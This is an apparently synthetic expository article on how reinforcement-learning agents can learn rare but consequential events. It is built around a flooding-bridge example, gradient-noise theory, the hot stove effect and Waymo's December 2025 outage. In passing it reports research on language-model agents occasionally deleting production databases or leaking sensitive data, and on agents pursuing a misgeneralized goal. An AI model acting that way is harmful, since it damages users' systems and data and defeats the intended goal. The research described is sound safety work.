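# Learning Rare Events: How Agents Can Be Trained on Infrequent but Consequential Features of Their Environment

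## Rare events and rare rules: definitions and a worked example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this as a = π(z), where a is the action, π is the policy and z is the agent's internal state (roughly, what it has retained of its observations so far). The return is the total reward the agent collects over an episode, such as one game or one trip, sometimes with later rewards discounted. A policy's value is its average return, and the aim of training is to find a policy with a high value. Much of the training takes place in a simulator, software that imitates the real environment, because mistakes there do little harm.

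An agent of this sort learns mostly about frequent events, which is a problem when a rare one decides the outcome. A market crash can ruin a trading agent that did well for years, and a gust of wind can overturn a robot that had mastered the terrain. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) started from cases like these and formalized the problem in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*.

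### A bridge that floods

Suppose a delivery agent makes the same trip over and over. It earns a reward of 10 for taking the long road and 11 for taking the bridge. Once in 1,000 trips the bridge floods, and the agent loses 5,000 if it crosses. A gauge on the riverbank reads high exactly when the bridge will flood, and the agent can see the gauge before it picks a route.

Three policies matter here.

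| Policy | Return on a dry trip | Return on a flood trip | Average return | Chance of disaster per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 11 | −5,000 | 5.989 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Never cross | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cross unless the gauge reads high | 11 | 10 | 10.999 | 0 |

The averages are weighted sums. Always crossing gives 0.999 × 11 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 10.989 − 5 = 5.989, and reading the gauge gives 0.999 × 11 + 0.001 × 10 = 10.999. Blind crossing beats the long road only if floods come less often than about once in 5,011 trips. At once in 1,000 trips, floods are rare enough to go unnoticed for a long time but about five times too common for blind crossing to be the better choice.

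### The mixture model

Frank and colleagues describe the environment as a mixture of two sets of dynamics. Write s for the current state, a for the agent's action and s′ for the next state. Then

p(s′ | s, a) = ε(s) g(s′ | s) + (1 − ε(s)) f(s′ | s, a).

At each step, the next state comes from the ordinary dynamics f with probability 1 − ε and from the rare dynamics g with the small probability ε. The agent's current action a affects the next state under f, but g and ε don't depend on a, so the action affects neither whether a rare event happens nor where it leads. Earlier actions can still change the probability of a rare event, because ε depends on the state. For example, ε is 0.001 on the bridge and zero on the long road.

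Frank and colleagues define a rare event as a transition into a set of states T that meets three conditions. First, the ordinary dynamics, f, never lead into T. Second, the environment can force the agent into T from at least one state. Third, for the policy in question, the gap between its true value V and V_f, the value it would have under f alone, must be large for at least one starting state. The definition sets no threshold for "large". Researchers who simulate queues or communication systems usually define rare events by probability alone, on the order of one in a thousand or less. The third condition excludes infrequent events that have little effect on the policy's value.

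The definition is also relative to the policy, which seems a bit odd at first. The river behaves identically under all three policies, but the flood is a rare event only for the agent that always crosses, for which V_f is 11 and V is 5.989. For the agent that never crosses, both values are 10, and for the agent that reads the gauge, they differ by 0.001.

This also happens outside toy examples. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, 2009), a master's thesis with the same title as the paper, describes the same problem with an agent that planned telecommunication networks. In a tree-shaped network, where only one path joins any two cities, a broken link cuts off traffic and causes severe losses. Once the agent could design the network, it learned to build redundant routes. Broken links then caused almost no loss, so they no longer met the definition, and simulating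 them more often no longer helped the agent learn. A rare event is therefore best read as one that has a low probability per trial and a large effect on the expected return of some policy the agent might well adopt.

That wording also covers good effects. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) studies an agent looking for a partner to cooperate with when most candidates will refuse whatever it offers. The rare event is meeting a willing partner, and the agent can fail by not recognising one.

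Safety work often uses a narrower measure. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) defines the rare event as a set of final states and computes the probability that an episode ends in one of them. When those final states are failures, this is the policy's failure probability. It is the right measure for deciding whether a vehicle may go on the road, but it ignores everything else the policy achieves. In the worked example, never crossing and reading the gauge both score zero, the best possible score. AI alignment research has a stricter notion, the catastrophe, which is an event so bad that the designers are unwilling to let it happen even once. By that standard, no toll saving could justify blind crossing, and the averages in the table would be irrelevant.

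### Whose doing is it?

The flood comes from outside the agent, and Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016), in *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, call features like the river level environment variables. In the physical world, chance sets these variables and the agent doesn't observe them, but a designer can set them in a simulator. Their example is a robot whose estimate of its own position is occasionally wrong, so that an obstacle is much nearer than it seems. If θ is the environment variable and f(π, θ) is the return of policy π under that setting (a different f from the one in the mixture model), the policy's value is the average of f(π, θ) over the natural distribution of θ. This formulation needs less prior knowledge than the 2008 model, in which Frank and colleagues assume that the designer already knows which states are the rare ones and how probable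 they are. Paul and colleagues need a variable they can control and its natural distribution, but they don't need to know in advance which settings, if any, are disastrous.

Other rare events originate with the agent. A language model picks each piece of its output at random according to learned probabilities, so two runs from the same prompt can differ. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studies the rare runs in which an agent deletes a production database or sends out sensitive data even though nothing unusual has happened in its environment. If a billion people run agents, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run is to be expected. The mixture model does not cover this case, because the small probability is in π rather than ε. Training can lower this probability directly, but it cannot stop a river from rising and can only teach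 the agent to be elsewhere when it does.

The boundary is blurry in practice. A driver who speeds doesn't cause the child to run into the road, but does turn a near miss into a collision. An agent's experience likewise depends on both the environment and the agent's own behavior. In *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) distinguish the skew that comes from the environment from the skew that the agent adds by returning to whatever has brought reward before. They suspect that the two reinforce each other. On the delivery route, an agent that has stopped using the bridge gets no more experience of it, wet or dry.

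### Rare rules

The flood follows a high gauge reading every time, so the agent faces a rare rule, which is a dependable regularity that the agent seldom sees. Without the gauge, the flood could be a pure accident, like a meteorite strike, and the agent could only decide how much exposure to accept.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), a paper on learning the rules of game worlds, represents each law of the environment as a precondition and an effect. The precondition is true or false for a given state and action, and the effect gives probabilities for what happens next when the precondition is true. At any moment most laws are inactive. A rare rule is a law whose precondition is seldom true. For the bridge, the precondition is "the gauge reads high and the agent crosses" and the effect is a loss of 5,000. Because the precondition includes the action, the rule's rarity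 depends partly on the agent. The rule applies once in 1,000 trips for the agent that always crosses, and never for the other two.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how hard such a rule can be to detect. It describes a small simulated software project in which bugs accumulate according to the project's "debt" divided by some number k, rounded down. If k is large, the rule has no visible effect until debt is large too. The rule is deterministic, but a policy that acts at random rarely builds up that much debt, and observing such a policy for the allotted steps was not enough to identify two of the five hidden rules tested. A policy that chose its actions to distinguish between the remaining candidates identified the exact rule after about 11 steps on average.

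How often a rule comes up is separate from how dependable it is. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) varies the two separately while training small language models on millions of text puzzles in which, for example, a key opens a chest. The exposure setting controls how often the rule appears in the training games, and the reliability setting controls how often the rule has changed, so that a hammer opens the chest and the key does not. The river gauge is an extreme case, with very low exposure and perfect reliability.

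The same puzzles show how useful an imperfect warning is. A working key still jams one time in five, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the rule has changed. If the rule has changed in 5% of games, one failure raises the probability of a change to 21%, a second to 57% and a third to 87%. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculate that using the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44%, which happens after two failures. The threshold for the bridge is much lower because a flood would cause a loss far larger than the gain from a safe crossing. Crossing is the better choice only while the probability of a flood is below one in 5,011. An agent that relied on a gauge that never gave a false alarm but missed a quarter of the floods would do worse than one that always took the long road.

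The high reading is a precursor, a term that safety engineers use in more than one way. The National Academies' *Understanding Accident Precursors* gives two definitions. Its workshop definition is anything without which the accident in a particular scenario could not happen. The looser one is a situation with some but not all of the ingredients of something worse. To be useful to an agent, a precursor must also be observable and come early enough to act on. A hairline crack inside a bridge pier would meet both definitions, but it would be useless to a delivery agent that cannot see it.

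People can sometimes learn a rule before it has ever taken effect. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud while they played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that come without instructions, and logged when each mechanism first took effect and when the player first understood it. Understanding came first in 57 of 1,425 cases, or 4%. For five language-model agents, the share ranged from about 7% to 11%. One player correctly identified a green square as the goal well before reaching it, presumably because goals in games tend to look like that. Prior knowledge can evidently substitute for experience, though it seldom did in these games. A person who sees a river gauge beside a low bridge can infer that the river floods without seeing it happen, but an agent with no prior knowledge would need to experience a flood.

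### Rare is not the same as absent

Rarely seeing something in training is different from never seeing it. Chan and colleagues trained an agent to respond to 50 objects, some of which appeared much more often than others. The agent looked almost perfect when tested at the training frequencies, but it responded correctly less than 60% of the time on the ten rarest objects. Training did include these objects, so showing them more often could conceivably fix the problem.

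In a DeepMind experiment (2017), an agent learned to cross a grid without touching lava. When the testers moved the lava, the agent ran straight into it. The new layout was absent from training rather than rare, so reweighting the training episodes could not have introduced it.

Engineers who certify driving systems make a similar distinction. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains that the standard ISO 21448 calls for proof that the system behaves safely in known scenarios, and separately for evidence that unknown, unsafe ones are sufficiently unlikely. On the delivery route, a flood at the familiar bridge is rare, but a flood at a new bridge with no gauge is absent, so the policy that scored 10.999 has no information on which to base a decision there.

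### Avoiding the danger and learning the rule

The lava agent had, in some sense, learned to avoid lava, but it evidently hadn't learned that lava is what to avoid. The bridge example quantifies a related gap. Moving from blind crossing to never crossing raises the average return from 5.989 to 10, and learning to read the gauge adds another 0.999. About four-fifths of the available improvement therefore comes from staying off the bridge, which requires no understanding of when it floods. An agent can stop crossing after one disastrous trip and have no further disasters, but its return will be mediocre. A test that counts only disasters cannot distinguish this agent from one that learned the rule.

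Varying the task can distinguish the two agents. The never-crossing agent takes the long road whatever the gauge reads, while the other agent chooses its route based on the reading. If the long road closes for repairs, the never-crossing agent has no basis for deciding when the bridge is safe, while the other still delivers on 999 trips out of 1,000.

Two theoretical results support this intuition. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that learning a policy that performs well across a sufficiently wide range of goals implies learning the environment's dynamics, and that one can recover those dynamics from the policy. Richens and Everitt (2024), as summarised in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), show that an agent that stays close to the best achievable return across a family of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of what generates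 its data. Neither result applies to an agent that performs well only on one route, with one bridge and one gauge, so such an agent need not have learned the dynamics or a causal model. Even an agent that scores 10.999 may have learned only to turn away when the needle is high, which would fail at the first river where the gauge is reversed.

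## Why ordinary training misses rare events

An agent that learns from ordinary trips can fail to discover that it should read the gauge, even though that policy is simple and earns the most on the delivery route. The agent may never be on the bridge during a flood. If it is, a single flood gives it a very noisy estimate of what to change, and it may then avoid the bridge for good. If the agent does improve, it has fewer failures to learn from.

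### Floods that never come

If each crossing has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood, an agent that crosses 1,000 times has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of never meeting one. After 3,000 crossings, that chance is still 5%. In general, an agent needs about 3/p crossings to have a 95% chance of meeting, at least once, an event with probability p per crossing.

An agent in the 37% that never saw the river rise has earned exactly 11 on every crossing and 10 on every trip by the long road. It would have the same data if the river never rose, so a better learning algorithm would not help unless it brought in knowledge from elsewhere. Real environments also contain many rules that rarely apply. If 100 independent rules each applied once in 1,000 trips on average, an agent making 3,000 trips would never encounter about five of them, on average.

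People have the same trouble with small samples. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), had 100 students choose between pairs of options. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press drew one outcome. They could press as often as they liked before choosing one button for real money. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% chose the gamble, compared with 72% of those who used the buttons.

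The students with buttons typically stopped after about 15 presses, roughly seven per button. Across the six problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicts. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. The same effect made students less likely to choose rare gains. When one option offered a 10% chance of winning 32 points, 18 of 25 students never saw the win, and only 20% chose that option, compared with 48% of those who read the odds.

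Memory seems to have mattered too. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, the later half predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half 59%. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so a learner that favours recent experience will tend to neglect it even after a long search.

Psychologists have argued over how much of this gap is psychological and how much is sampling error. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain. For a learning agent, sampling error alone is enough to cause the problem. The students' rare outcomes also had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, which is fairly high for this subject.

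### Removing the storms

In principle, an agent that has never encountered a severe event might infer what one is like from milder ones, such as a large flood from many small rises in a river. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this idea on FourCastNet, a neural network that uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state six hours later. Because FourCastNet is a predictor and not an agent, the experiment tests what a network can learn from its data but doesn't address exploration.

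The full training set covers 1979 to 2015. Sun and colleagues made a copy without any snapshot in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hectopascals somewhere in the tropics (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm). This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. As a control, they deleted a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms. In two further copies, they removed the strong storms from only the Western Pacific or only the North Atlantic. They trained five networks on each of the five sets, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

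The networks that had seen strong storms forecast the test storms fairly well, though they tended to make them too weak. The control networks did about as well as those trained on the full data, so losing a quarter of the data made little difference when that quarter was ordinary. The networks trained without strong storms failed, with forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals while the real storms went below 970. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training set, these networks predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5, and nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

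All these networks forecast global weather, tropical weather and weak cyclones about equally well. An engineer who compared them on the usual scores, which measure average accuracy, would have missed the problem.

Networks trained without one ocean's strong tropical storms did much better on those storms than networks trained without any strong tropical storms, evidently because they could carry over some of what they had learned from other oceans. Strong storms outside the tropics, with equally low pressures, were in every training set but didn't help, presumably because different physics drives them. So experience of a rare event can transfer between places, but only if the mechanism is similar. For the delivery agent, a flood at another bridge would probably be more useful than any number of ordinary rainy days at this one.

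The experiment covers one network design and one kind of weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three newer models on 178 tropical cyclones and finds that two operational AI models had a larger relative advantage over a leading conventional forecasting system near cyclones than they had globally. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the newer evaluation did not remove strong storms from the training data and retrain the models. Sun and colleagues also did not test rarity itself. The snapshots they removed made up a quarter of the data, and the model failed because it was trained on none of them.

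### The curse of rarity

Even if the training data contain a few floods, an agent may have trouble learning from them. Most modern agents are neural networks, whose parameters are adjusted in small steps during training. At each step, the program averages over a batch of samples to estimate the gradient, the direction of change that raises the objective fastest. Liu and Feng argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) that rare events make this estimate extremely noisy. They prefer "curse of rarity" to the more familiar "long tail" because their argument depends less on the exact shape of the distribution than on the fact that dangerous situations are very infrequent and can arise from a huge number of combinations of weather, road layout and behaviour.

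Their Theorem 1 compares two ways of estimating the gradient. Let Y be one component of the gradient computed from a single sample, and let μ = E[Y] be its true average. Let I equal 1 if the sample is safety-critical and 0 if it is ordinary, and let p be the probability that I = 1. With n independent samples, the two estimates are

G_all = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ and G_rare = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ Iᵢ.

G_rare sets the contribution of every ordinary sample to zero but still divides by the total number of samples, n. The theorem requires that ordinary data contribute zero expected gradient, E[Y(1 − I)] = 0. Individual ordinary samples may still have large gradients, as long as these cancel on average.

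1. Both estimates are correct on average: E[G_rare] = E[G_all] = μ.
2. Dropping ordinary data never increases the variance: Var(G_rare) ≤ Var(G_all).
3. If also E[Y²I] = p E[Y²], so that squared gradients are on average as large for critical samples as for all samples, then Var(G_all) ≥ (1/p) Var(G_rare).

To prove part 1, we write Y = YI + Y(1 − I). The ordinary term, Y(1 − I), has mean zero by the condition, so E[YI] = E[Y] = μ.

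For part 2, I² = I because I is either 0 or 1. Hence n Var(G_rare) = E[Y²I] − μ², while n Var(G_all) = E[Y²] − μ². Since Y²I is never larger than Y², the inequality follows.

For part 3, substituting the extra assumption gives n Var(G_rare) = p E[Y²] − μ². Because p is at most 1, this is no more than p E[Y²] − pμ², which equals p times n Var(G_all). Dividing by p gives the result.

Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing "exponentially" with rarity, but the growth is exponential only because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale, r = −log₁₀ p. An event with probability one in 1,000 has a rarity of 3, and one with probability one in a million has a rarity of 6. The factor in part 3 is 10ʳ, which equals 1/p, so an event that is ten times rarer makes the ratio of the two variances at least ten times larger.

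### What discarding ordinary data can and can't do

Training only on the rare data removes the noise from ordinary samples, but it doesn't supply any rare samples that were missing. Suppose every critical sample gives the same gradient m. Then μ = pm, and the variance of G_rare is p(1 − p)m²/n. The standard error relative to the true gradient is therefore √((1 − p)/(np)), which still grows as p shrinks because the gradient shrinks faster than the noise.

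Under the assumptions of part 3, these are roughly the numbers of samples needed for a relative error of 10%.

| Probability of a critical sample | Using all data | Using only critical data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 trillion | 100 million |

Discarding ordinary data is a large improvement, but in both rows the agent must still collect about 100 critical samples, and more if those samples differ from one another.

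The theorem's main condition also fails on the delivery route. Suppose the agent ignores the gauge and takes the bridge half the time. A standard training method makes the chosen route more likely if its return is above a baseline, here 10.5, and less likely if it is below. With the usual formula for a two-way choice, where positive contributions to the gradient favour the bridge, a dry crossing contributes +0.25. A trip by the long road also contributes +0.25, because its return of 10 is below the baseline. A flooded crossing contributes about −2,505.

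The true gradient is the average of these, about −1.0, so the agent should cross less often. But a batch of 100 trips has a 95% chance of containing no flooded crossing, and then the estimate is +0.25, which has the wrong sign. A batch with one flooded crossing gives an estimate of about −24.8. No batch of this size gives an estimate close to the true gradient, although the average over many batches is correct.

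Here the ordinary trips contribute about +0.25 to the average and the floods about −1.25. Dropping the ordinary trips would leave the gradient's direction right but make it about 25% too large. If floods came only once in 10,000 trips, the direction would be wrong too. Blind crossing would be the better route, but an agent that learned only from floods would still learn to avoid the bridge, because only the ordinary trips show that the bridge is usually worth one point more.

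Liu and Feng acknowledge that the condition mainly simplifies the analysis, and that a near-zero contribution from ordinary data would be enough. This weaker condition fits their own example better, because they train simulated cars to behave dangerously around a vehicle under test, and moments without danger usually contain no information about how to do that. The extra assumption in part 3 is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still largely random. That assumption fails for the bridge, where a flood produces a gradient about 10,000 times as large as a dry crossing does.

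So the theorem is best read as a precise account of one source of noise, not as a general reason to discard data. The problem it describes does occur in practice. According to Liu and Feng, common cases often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one in the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, while existing methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one.

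### The hot stove effect

If the agent stops using the bridge, it also stops collecting data about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this problem the hot stove effect. They show that learners who repeat what has worked become biased against risky and unfamiliar options, because they rarely retry an option that looked bad at first and so have little chance to correct that impression. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, illustrates this with a cat that will not jump even on a cold stove.

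Suppose the agent keeps a running average for each route, always takes the route with the higher average, and meets its first flood on the hundredth crossing. The bridge's average drops from 11 to about −39. The agent switches to the long road and never returns, so the estimate stays at −39, although the true average for blind crossing is 5.989. Even if the agent returned, it would need more than 5,011 crossings in total, with no second flood, before the bridge's average rose above 10.

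An agent that can't read the gauge is right to stop using the bridge, but it then never learns to read the gauge. The needle was high on the day of the flood, but other things may also have been unusual that day, such as heavy rain or a closed lane. The agent can't tell from a single flood which of them mattered, and it no longer makes the crossings that could help it find out.

Giving recent outcomes more weight changes the problem but doesn't solve it. Many learning programs do this by moving an estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward each new outcome. With a fraction of 1%, one flood again takes the estimate from 11 to about −39. If the agent has to keep crossing, the estimate climbs back above 10 after about 390 dry crossings, well before the next flood is due on average, and the agent then neglects the danger. If the agent is free to leave, it stops crossing for good, because without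 new crossings the estimate stays where the flood put it.

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias appears whenever a learner takes fewer further samples after a worse start, even if the learner never stops sampling entirely. In the simplest example, payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero, because ten new draws dilute a lucky start more than one new draw dilutes an unlucky one.

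The bias in this example grows in proportion to the standard deviation of the payoffs, which is a problem for learning about rare disasters. On the bridge, the standard deviation of a single crossing is about 158, while the two routes differ by only about 4 on average. The example's formula doesn't apply directly to the bridge, whose payoffs are far from normally distributed, but Denrell's general result holds for any payoff distribution with a finite average. Updating beliefs by Bayes' rule offers limited protection. A Bayesian learner's estimates are correct on average across all the cases it might face, but when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, most such learners still end up with estimates below that average.

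The bias disappears as samples accumulate, so an obvious response is to have the agent keep trying the bridge occasionally. If it crosses blindly on 1% of its trips, it will meet a flood about once in 100,000 trips and lose 5,000 each time. Denrell and March found a similar trade-off. Slower or less precise learning makes a learner more willing to try risky options, but also more likely to persist with options that really are bad. The experiments do much less harm in a simulator, which is a strong reason to do this kind of learning there.

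### Better agents have less to learn from

Training gets harder as the agent improves. Liu and Feng point out that a safer vehicle meets fewer safety-critical events, so a learning system has less data to learn from. Suppose the delivery agent has learned to read the gauge but overlooks a high reading one time in ten. It fails once in 10,000 trips, so it needs about a million trips to collect 100 failures. Once it overlooks only one high reading in 100, it needs about ten million trips to collect the same number.

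Each further improvement also adds less to the average return. Reducing missed readings from one in ten to one in 100 adds about 0.45 per trip, and reducing them further to one in 1,000 adds about 0.045. As failures become rarer, an agent that maximises average return therefore gains less from removing them and has noisier data to learn from, although an operator who worries about each lost van may still want them removed.

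This matters when some danger remains and training continues, but not when the agent has removed the danger altogether, as the planner in Frank's thesis did by building redundant network routes. Gradient updates from ordinary trips still favour the bridge, and a neural network uses many of the same parameters for high and low readings. A long run of dry crossings may therefore weaken the agent's response to a high reading, with no flood to restore it.

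Near misses relieve the shortage somewhat. Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of their article, that crash records alone are not enough to train a vehicle. The critical data should also include cases in which the vehicle avoided a crash, because the program needs to compare what went wrong with what went right. Near misses are usually more common than crashes, so they also give the program more to learn from, but they too become scarcer as the vehicle learns to avoid dangerous situations.

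### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or in the middle of intersections.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars did have a rule for dark traffic lights, which is to treat the intersection as a four-way stop. But they sometimes also send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked well in smaller outages.

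In a filing with California's regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the peak of the outage. In more than 96% of them, the car resumed driving by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. In its account of a later city hearing, SFCTA, the county transportation authority, recorded at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reported that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

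A dark traffic light is a fairly ordinary problem for one car, but in this case a large part of the fleet met dark lights at once, which was rare. Testing one car at one dark intersection would have missed the problem, and so would experience of small outages, because the delay depended on how many other cars were requesting help. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote workers it had for each car. An operating procedure was also at least partly the cause, so the way Waymo trains its driving software does not explain the whole episode.

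Waymo's main technical change was to give its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. The company also revised its emergency procedures. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that, at the hearing in March 2026, product director Chinmay Jain said Waymo could now notify the whole fleet of an outage, so that cars at dark lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance." The notice serves much the same purpose as the river gauge, since it informs each car of a condition that the car could not reliably infer from one dark light.

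## Designing a simulated world that contains rare rules

Waymo sent its cars better information about outages only after an outage had stranded them. In a simulator, a designer can supply the hazard and its warning in advance and make the hazard as common as training requires. For the bridge world, this takes six steps: list the hazards, write each one as a rule, make its frequency adjustable, vary its appearance and surroundings, add false alarms, and hold out some variants for testing.

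### From a list of hazards to rules

The list can draw on accident reports, near misses and people who know the route. An entry like "the bridge floods" is too vague for a simulator, which needs a trigger and an effect. For the agent to learn anything useful, the designer must also supply a precursor and a response that helps. Three entries for the bridge world might look like this.

| Rule | Trigger | Precursor | Effect | Possible response |
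|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | River covers the deck while the agent crosses | High gauge reading | Loss of 5,000 | Take the long road |
| Ice | Agent crosses an icy deck at full speed | Frost on the railings | Loss of 50 | Cross slowly, for a return of 10 |
| Landslide | Agent takes the long road while it is blocked | Sign at the junction | Failed delivery, for a return of 0 | Take the bridge if the gauge is low |

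Without the gauge, the agent can learn only one policy for all conditions, and at the natural flood frequency the best such policy is to take the long road every time. A gauge on the far bank wouldn't help, because the agent would see it too late. The agent's choice of road must also affect the outcome. If the simulator deducted 5,000 for a flood whichever road the agent took, the flood would only add noise to the returns.

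The simulated world includes landslides partly to penalize avoidance. If floods come on one training trip in five, and ice is ignored, an agent that never crosses earns only 0.8 less per trip than one that reads the gauge. That is a weak incentive compared with losses of 5,000. If landslides also independently block the long road on one trip in five, the gap grows to 2.4.

### How often the rule should appear

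The river level is an environment variable, so the designer can choose how often the river floods. An agent needs about 100,000 crossings to encounter 100 floods at the natural frequency, but only 500 if the river floods on one crossing in five. If the designer also wants variety, such as 100 floods for each of 20 kinds of gauge, the agent needs two million crossings at the natural frequency and 10,000 at the higher one.

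The best-known measurements of how much exposure an agent needs come from CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent runs past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

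They also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels, as Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) report in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and larger shares helped more. A reader of *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco's (2021) announcement of the results, estimated from the chart that 2% had cut the wrong-goal failures to a third. The reader also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose, so the extra variety may have made the game harder to learn.

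Two percent of 100,000 levels is still 2,000 levels, and 2% is not a general threshold. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in three grid worlds, with between one in 100,000 and one in ten training levels separating the shortcut from the real goal. In one world, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and keys are usually scarce, so collecting every key is usually sensible. Agents kept pursuing the corner or the keys until the share of separating levels reached about 10%. For the dish, about 1% was enough. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish world.

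Their Theorem 1 explains how an agent can see rare levels in training without those levels changing what it learns. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and α is the share of levels in which the shortcut and the real goal require different behavior. An agent that follows the shortcut loses at most 1 on each of these levels and does as well as possible on all others, so its average return is at most α below the best. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the shortcut.

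On the bridge, returns run from −5,000 to 11, a range of 5,011. Blind crossing falls short of the best policy by 5.01, or 0.1% of the range, which equals the flood's frequency. Never crossing falls short by only 0.02% of the range. Training accurate to 0.1% could therefore stop at either policy. If the flood came once in five crossings, blind crossing would fall short by 20% of the range and be much easier to rule out. The theorem shows only that a shortcut is possible. The policy the agent learns depends on which is easiest to learn with its network and training method.

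These thresholds may not apply to disasters, because a flood brings a huge penalty, while a mouse that misses the cheese only goes without a reward. With such a large penalty, the agent could learn from fewer examples, or it could learn erratically, as the noisy gradients on the bridge suggest.

### Varying the right things

CoinRun's 100,000 levels differed in layout and obstacles, but that variety didn't teach the agent to seek the coin, because the coin was always in the same place. If every simulated flood came with rain, an agent could likewise stay off the bridge on rainy days and ignore the gauge. So the designer needs heavy rain without floods, and floods under clear skies, which rain upstream can cause. The gauge should differ from bridge to bridge in colour, shape and position, and on some gauges the needle should fall as the river rises, with the scale marked to match.

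It is hard to predict which cue an agent will learn to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, so colour evidently mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually guided these agents more than colour did. A designer who relied on the first result and varied only the gauge's colour might therefore train an agent that recognised only one shape of dial.

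Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even when the second target had none of the same features. When the two targets shared a feature, agents learned less about the new one. This is a reason to vary the gauges from the start, since an agent that spends its first million trips with a round red dial may keep looking for round red things.

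The range of variation needed also differs between tasks. *coinrun videos*, a collection of recordings of the CoinRun agents, shows an agent that trained with the coin anywhere in the right-hand 20% of the level and learned to collect it wherever the testers put it. Langosco and colleagues used a maze with cheese near the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. Agents kept using the location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

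### Random parameters and rare combinations

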